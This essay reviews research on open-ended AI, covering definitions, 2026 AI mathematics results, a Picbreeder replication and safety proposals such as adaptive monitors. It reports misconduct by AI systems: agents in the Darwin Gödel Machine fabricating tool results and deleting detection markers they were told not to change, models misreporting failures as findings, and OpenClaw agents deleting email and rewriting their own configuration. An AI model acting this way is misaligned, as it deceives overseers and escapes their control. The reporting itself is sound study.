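The title of the paper refers to artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. The argument takes only a few lines in the original. With an unstated premise filled in, it is:

1. ASI, by definition, does a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. Those tasks include discovering new knowledge and technology. (This is the unstated premise.)
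3. Humans make such discoveries through open-ended invention.
4. Anything that does better than humans at discovery must therefore be open-ended too.

The argument fails without premise 2, because superhuman skill does not always require endless novelty. A program that played Go perfectly would be superhuman and would never need another strategy. A collection of unchanging programs, each unbeatable at one task, could cover a wide range of tasks. One could reasonably reply that nobody would call an AI superhuman if it couldn't match human scientists, but this reply puts most of the conclusion into the definition of ASI.

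Even if premise 2 is true, comparing a system with individual humans supports only finite open-endedness, because no individual makes discoveries without end. A system could do better than every scientist over a working life and then run out of ideas. Supporting infinite open-endedness requires a comparison with humanity as a whole, which keeps discovering things because each generation passes on what it has learned.

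Learnability raises a different problem, because an ASI might make discoveries that no human can follow. It would still be superhuman but not open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues accept that systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers, and that an ASI with a better memory might judge itself open-ended long after humans had stopped doing so. So the claim that ASI must be open-ended is most plausible when the observer can be anyone, including the ASI itself. Hughes and colleagues also argue that humans should be able to keep learning from an ASI, but this is a separate claim about which systems are worth building, and they defend it mainly on safety grounds.

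### Whether novel output makes a system better

Even if every ASI were open-ended, an open-ended system might make no progress towards ASI. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without discovering anything that improves its performance. The coin-tossing score is an extreme case, since there is nothing to get better at.

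Their alternative is about environments and the rewards available in them. They use bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts, θ. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose an action with an expected reward of at least ρ:

B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward ≥ ρ.

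The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice of action A reflects the unknown facts θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows at least in proportion to time.

Most standard bandit problems fail this test. With eight possible actions, for instance, no reward level requires more than three bits, because three bits are enough to identify one action in eight. Problems with infinitely many actions also fail if the actions' average rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Logarithmic growth does not count as open-ended here, nor did it for Bedau and colleagues.

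Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes. It amounts to an endless row of switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so only about one in six is worth turning on. The agent sees only the total, with some noise. It can always find another good switch, but only by gathering new information. A standard method called Thompson sampling, which guesses the hidden values and acts as if the guess were right, fails because it would turn on infinitely many switches. An agent limited to a fixed number of switches stops improving. Thompson sampling does work when it is applied to a set of switches that expands at a suitable rate.

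The objection is strong against using novelty and learnability to guide work on more capable AI. It is weaker against the definition in general, because evolution and art have no agreed reward to measure. The new definition is also limited to bandits, where an action never changes the situation the agent faces next.

### The 2024 forecast and the mathematics of 2026

The verdict on foundation models applied to how companies trained them in 2024. Hughes and colleagues compared these models to the noisy television. If the training data are fixed and the model could learn them, an observer could too, and the novelty would eventually run out. They granted that a model may look open-ended to humans, who cannot remember everything it covers. They also forecast that improvement from scaling alone, on passively collected data, would "soon plateau" short of ASI, partly because the written record contains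 mostly finished discoveries and seldom the process that led to them.

AI systems have since made major discoveries in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, which Aaronson (2026) described the next day in *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes researchers had been using. Another was a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, which takes a completely different approach from earlier methods. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a foundation model can only return what an observer of its training data could have predicted.

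These results don't refute the forecast about passive scaling, though, because developers now also train leading models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, one of the paths to open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues recommended. They also wrote that a model might recombine ideas in an open-ended way if it had an external measure of validity. Mathematics has an unusually good one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and some of the 372 results came with Lean certificates. The 2024 verdict no longer describes the leading systems, partly because developers did what Hughes and colleagues advised.

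It is less clear that humans can learn the mathematics. Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without AI help, and had to ask a model to assemble a key claim from statements scattered across it. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 200 days.

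Still, people can learn from a result without following its proof. Later in November, OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was astonished that an AI could prove any such limit. But for anyone who knew the October result, 9/4 was at least a natural guess. Two months of results are too few to establish either condition, but so far they support novelty much better than learnability.

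### Research without a clear target

AI systems have done less well when the problem is not stated exactly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, and in research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

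Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models, and compared the results with a method that humans had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains after accounting for training time, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the novelty of their work. The test covered only one task, and both models had successors by the time the results came out. But the task had a measurable goal, so the lack of a checkable answer cannot fully explain the difference from mathematics.

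### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, let visitors breed pictures with no set goal. Each picture came from a small neural network that turned the coordinates of a point into a colour. A visitor picked the pictures they liked, the program mutated the networks behind them, and the visitor picked again. Anyone could continue from a published picture, and people produced faces, insects and cars that nobody had set out to make.

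For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with a vision-language model, which can process both images and text. They mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model looked at 100 pictures from the archive, then continued from one of them or started from scratch. It chose parents from 15 candidates in each of 20 generations, then published a picture with a title. Each condition had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

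The researchers measured how well the pictures covered 1,824 everyday objects (recall), how varied they were in appearance and in meaning, and how evenly the family tree of pictures branched. Higher numbers mean more of each:

| Condition | Recall | Visual variety | Variety of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
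| Model, 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| All choices random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

With default settings, the model made recognisable pictures, but they were hardly more varied than those produced by random choice. It kept returning to the same pictures and published dozens of slight variations on them. Adding some random choices increased the variety, but too many made the pictures less clear. More memory did not reliably help. When the model had access to ten earlier steps, several runs produced mostly near-identical pictures of soda cans.

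Giving the model one of 1,000 personalities written by another language model seems to have helped most. The archives scored slightly higher than the human one for variety of meaning, but 10 to 20 per cent of their pictures were noisy patterns that showed nothing in particular. The measure depends on captions written by a language model, so different descriptions of noise may have counted as different meanings. Earle and colleagues compare the noisy pictures to adversarial attacks, inputs that fool a neural network.

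The ancestry of two similar pictures of cars illustrates the difference. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model's line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car, so most of its steps stayed close to the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the same set-up, though current models may do better.

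## Safety concerns about open-ended AI

Picbreeder's builders chose the site's rules but not the pictures it produced. Unexpected pictures are harmless, but a similar open-ended process that designed robots might produce a harmful one. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can keep such a process safe without losing its creativity.

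In directed search, an algorithm optimises for a desired result that a designer has written down as a formal objective. Open-ended search instead has the designer set up conditions in which many different things can arise, in the hope that some will be valuable. Examples of open-ended search include artificial-life worlds such as Tierra and machine-learning programs that invent new neural networks or learning algorithms.

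Ecoffet and colleagues attribute safety problems to gaps between what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Suppose someone had started biological evolution to produce beneficial intelligence. The search rewarded only survival and reproduction, but the humans it produced want food, sex and justice. In directed search, the reward is usually close to what the designer wants, because someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer chooses the reward by guessing which conditions will lead to good results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

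Ecoffet and colleagues also think that agents may do well to depart from what the search rewarded. People use contraception and make art, neither of which maximises reproduction, and they trace nearly everything of moral worth to this freedom. Safety researchers usually try to prevent such departures, so the controls that would make agents predictable might also rule out the best agents. But in this example, humans are judging the results of the process that produced them. A designer who wanted as many descendants as possible would regard contraception as a failure.

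The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unharmed. One difference is that breeders inspect each generation before choosing the parents of the next, which nobody could do with the toads. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing predictability by running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. The designer can foresee less of the outcome when the copies end up further apart.

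### Different in kind or only harder

In *Alignment Newsletter #115*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah welcomed the paper but expected the safety work to be much like that needed for advanced AI built by deep reinforcement learning. Shah thought the difficulty would differ but saw no new kind of problem. A reader was inclined to agree and asked whether there were any distinctive features.

The designer's indirect influence doesn't clearly distinguish open-ended AI from reinforcement learning, where designers also choose rewards and environments, and agents can also learn goals that nobody intended. Unlike Shah, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) treats the risks of agents that modify themselves as more than extensions of familiar ones. Yet its examples include reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) and insecure tools, which are problems for ordinary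 agents too. The clearest difference is that a system that keeps changing can become dangerous after testing ends, which matters in practice whether or not it is a difference in kind.

### Five areas of concern

Hughes and colleagues treat humans and AI as parts of one process in which each learns from the other, and look for problems in five areas:

- AI creation and agency. A system may discover something that people can use for harm. The danger grows if the system also acts on its discoveries, since open-ended search is an aggressive form of exploration.
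- Humans understanding AI creations. People cannot oversee a system properly unless they at least partly grasp the significance of what it produces, and this gets harder as the products become more complex.
- Humans guiding AI creation. An open-ended system often has no clear objective for anyone to adjust. It may also disappear into obscure theorems or useless proteins, so it needs to bring important surprises to its users' attention.
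- Human society adapting. Governments may have to respond quickly to new technologies. If they wait for more information, a harmful technology may become entrenched.
- Emergent risks of the whole. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Two open-ended systems could even interact so that neither remains open-ended, leaving society less able to respond to new problems.

Hughes and colleagues claim that a system may be unsafe if humans can no longer follow it. They add that it is also no longer open-ended for those humans, because they have stopped learning from it. A developer who wants people to keep learning from a system therefore has a reason besides safety to keep it understandable.

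The learnability requirement gives less protection than it seems to. A system that an observer can no longer learn from stops counting as open-ended for that observer, but it keeps running. AlphaZero's training continues after an average Go player can no longer learn from it, and the system can still be open-ended for an expert or for itself. Not every developer needs human observers to keep up, either. OpenAI's mathematical results were valuable even though people had understood almost none of the proofs when they came out. Learnability is also not enough for safety, since people may get better at predicting a system they cannot stop.

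Developers could regularly test whether seeing more of a system's history still improves people's predictions about it. If it no longer did, that would be a warning sign that human oversight was weakening, though developers would still have to decide to act on it.

### Seven risks and what they rest on

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and list seven risks. Two concern knowledge. Future artifacts are hard to predict and past ones are hard to explain, because a small early change can alter the course of a whole run. Two more concern control. Guidance that worked at first may stop working as the system changes, and the system's values may drift or emerge from interactions between harmless parts.

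The list also includes wasted resources and harm to society. FunSearch, a program that searches for mathematical discoveries, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. Discoveries might arrive faster than institutions can adapt to them, with nobody clearly responsible for the results. The seventh risk is a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety.

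The novelty condition implies only that a system is unpredictable, not that it is harmful, since a system could keep surprising people with harmless pictures. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires some account of human values. In arguing about control, they also assume that an open-ended system has no fixed objective, which the definition they adopt does not require. AlphaGo counts as open-ended under that definition, even though its training rewarded only winning at Go.

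Even the unpredictability is limited, because the novelty condition concerns an observer who stops learning at a given step. In the coin-tossing example, someone who stops watching at step 10 has an expected squared error of 90 for the score at step 100, while someone who keeps watching has an expected squared error of only 1 for each next score. If the amount added or subtracted grew with every toss, the error for the next score would grow too, and the system would still meet both conditions. The definition therefore leaves open whether an overseer who keeps watching can predict what the system will do next, which is what matters most for safety.

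### The formula for failed certification

Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can certify an open-ended system as safe once and for all. In slightly simplified notation, let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer at step t expects from artifact T, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. Certification fails if there are steps t < T < T′ such that:

R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε.

The formula is meant to capture the risk that an artifact that seems safe may be a poor guide to later ones, but it uses the observer's knowledge at step t for both artifacts. Suppose ε is 0.1, and at step 10 the observer expects a harm of 0.02 from artifact 11 and 0.3 from artifact 50. The formula counts this as a failure, although the observer has seen the danger 40 steps ahead and can stop the system. If the observer instead expects a harm of 0.02 from every future artifact, and artifact 50 turns out to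 be a disaster, the formula counts no failure. The paper's matching formula for misalignment has the same flaw.

A better version would compare two estimates of the same artifact, made at different times:

R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(s, T) > ε, for some s > t.

An observer of an open-ended system may miss an artifact's danger at first and recognise it later, in the worst case only after the artifact exists. Learnability gives some reason to expect the observer to revise its estimate of the danger, because predictions improve with more history, but the new estimate may be lower or higher.

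### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. Speed here means the rate at which a system produces artifacts. They call the trade-off structural but do not derive it from the definition or measure the three quantities.

One cited example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This fits the idea that safety work can lag behind rapid growth. But the example includes no comparison with a slower or less inventive project, and the number of users does not measure how fast a system produces new things. Insecure add-ons are also common in ordinary software.

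With a fixed amount of oversight, more speed or novelty in an open-ended system probably means less safety. If reviewers have 100 hours a week, they can spend two hours on each of 50 artifacts but only half an hour on each of 200, and stranger artifacts will take longer to check. Better tools or more reviewers could improve speed, novelty and safety together, so the trade-off depends on resources and is not inherent to open-ended systems.

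### Remedies

Developers can keep testing a system that keeps changing. An experiment by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, supports this. They let a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and store the strategies it had learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the stored strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although the underlying model had not changed. In another experiment, they tested two models every ten steps during 200 steps of self-training and found that safety gradually declined.

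A single test at the start would have missed both declines. However, Shao and colleagues did not measure novelty or learnability, so their results are about agents that change, whether or not they are open-ended. They also knew what to test for, whereas tests of an open-ended system would have to cover kinds of behaviour that nobody has seen yet. This is why Sheth and colleagues want tests that change along with the system.

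Developers could also limit how new or complex each artifact may be, or keep the search close to behaviour they know to be safe. POET gives some reason for optimism, since its terrains are learnable, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the small size of each mutation. But if each approved artifact becomes a new starting point, many small steps can take the system far from anything the developers originally approved. Keeping the starting points fixed would avoid this, but the system would then probably run out of new things to find.

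Sheth and colleagues suggest overseeing open-ended AI with monitors that are cheap to run, check everything, and pass doubtful cases to more capable supervisors, including humans. The monitors would have to adapt to new kinds of artifact, and might be open-ended themselves. But an open-ended monitor would be unpredictable in the same way as the system it watched, so it would need oversight too. Interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, might help. However, Ecoffet and colleagues warn that if a search invents new kinds of neural network, researchers trying to understand them could face a task like that of neuroscientists, who still cannot fully explain the brain.

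### Opposing views

Some researchers see open-ended search as a way to make AI more robust. For instance, it can generate many different attacks on a model so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but argue that the same creativity can lead to failures that are harder to predict. The two positions are compatible because developers can search for attacks on a fixed model in isolation and discard the results, whereas a deployed agent may act on what it discovers. The benefit is a good reason not to treat all open-ended methods as dangerous, but it does little to show that deploying open-ended agents is safe.

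Others expect groups of agents to develop cooperation and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues respond that cooperation seen in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer run with fewer constraints, and that groups can also make failures worse. This seems right, since agents can cooperate on something harmful.

A more sceptical objection is that safety constraints will either fail or remove the benefits of open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks, without broad limits on development. This reply partly answers the worry about excessive restriction, although their introduction says the risks must be addressed "before further development". The reply does not answer the worry that constraints will fail.

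### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, provides evidence from a working system. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", which changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

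The process starts with one simple agent, built around a language model that never changes. The agent can run commands and edit files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
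4. The new agent takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it works and can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These scores are low by current standards. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Progress soon slowed when only the original agent made changes, and results were also worse when each agent could build only on the latest version. On SWE-bench, the best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

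Zhang and colleagues also reported that the system gamed its objective. The underlying model sometimes produced made-up results for tools it had not run. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding this. One agent largely solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers used to detect made-up results, despite an instruction not to change them. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the researchers caught this because the archive records every change. Hiding the detection code from the agents had made such gaming less common but had not prevented it. The edit was short, so a limit on the size of changes would probably not have stopped it.

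The system is partly open-ended because it keeps agents that are not yet the best, and later agents build on them. But its score cannot exceed 100 per cent, humans fixed the rules for choosing parents, and Zhang and colleagues contrast its single objective with "true open-ended processes". They did not measure whether an observer found the agents novel and learnable. Someone could test this by studying the first 40 agents, predicting the features of later ones, and checking whether seeing more of the archive improved the predictions.

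*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The paper calls them "fully open-ended", but greater freedom to change does not establish novelty or learnability either.

The gaming supports Shah's view, because any system that optimises a fixed score can be expected to game it. Sheth and colleagues themselves list reward hacking under general AI safety, and associate open-ended systems with drifting values and cascading failures. Self-modification could still make the problem worse, since an agent that cheats can pass the cheat on to its descendants.

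### The OpenClaw incidents

The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite are further from open-endedness as they define it. In one, an OpenClaw agent working on a user's email shortened its memory to save space and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. This was a serious failure of memory and control, but deleting email does not produce a new kind of artifact, and an agent that never learned anything could fail in the same way.

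In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This is closer to the concern about drifting values, because the agent was changing the text meant to guide it. Sheth and colleagues fairly describe such agents as showing "precursor dynamics". However, there is no evidence that the agent's behaviour became steadily more novel or that an observer could learn to predict it.
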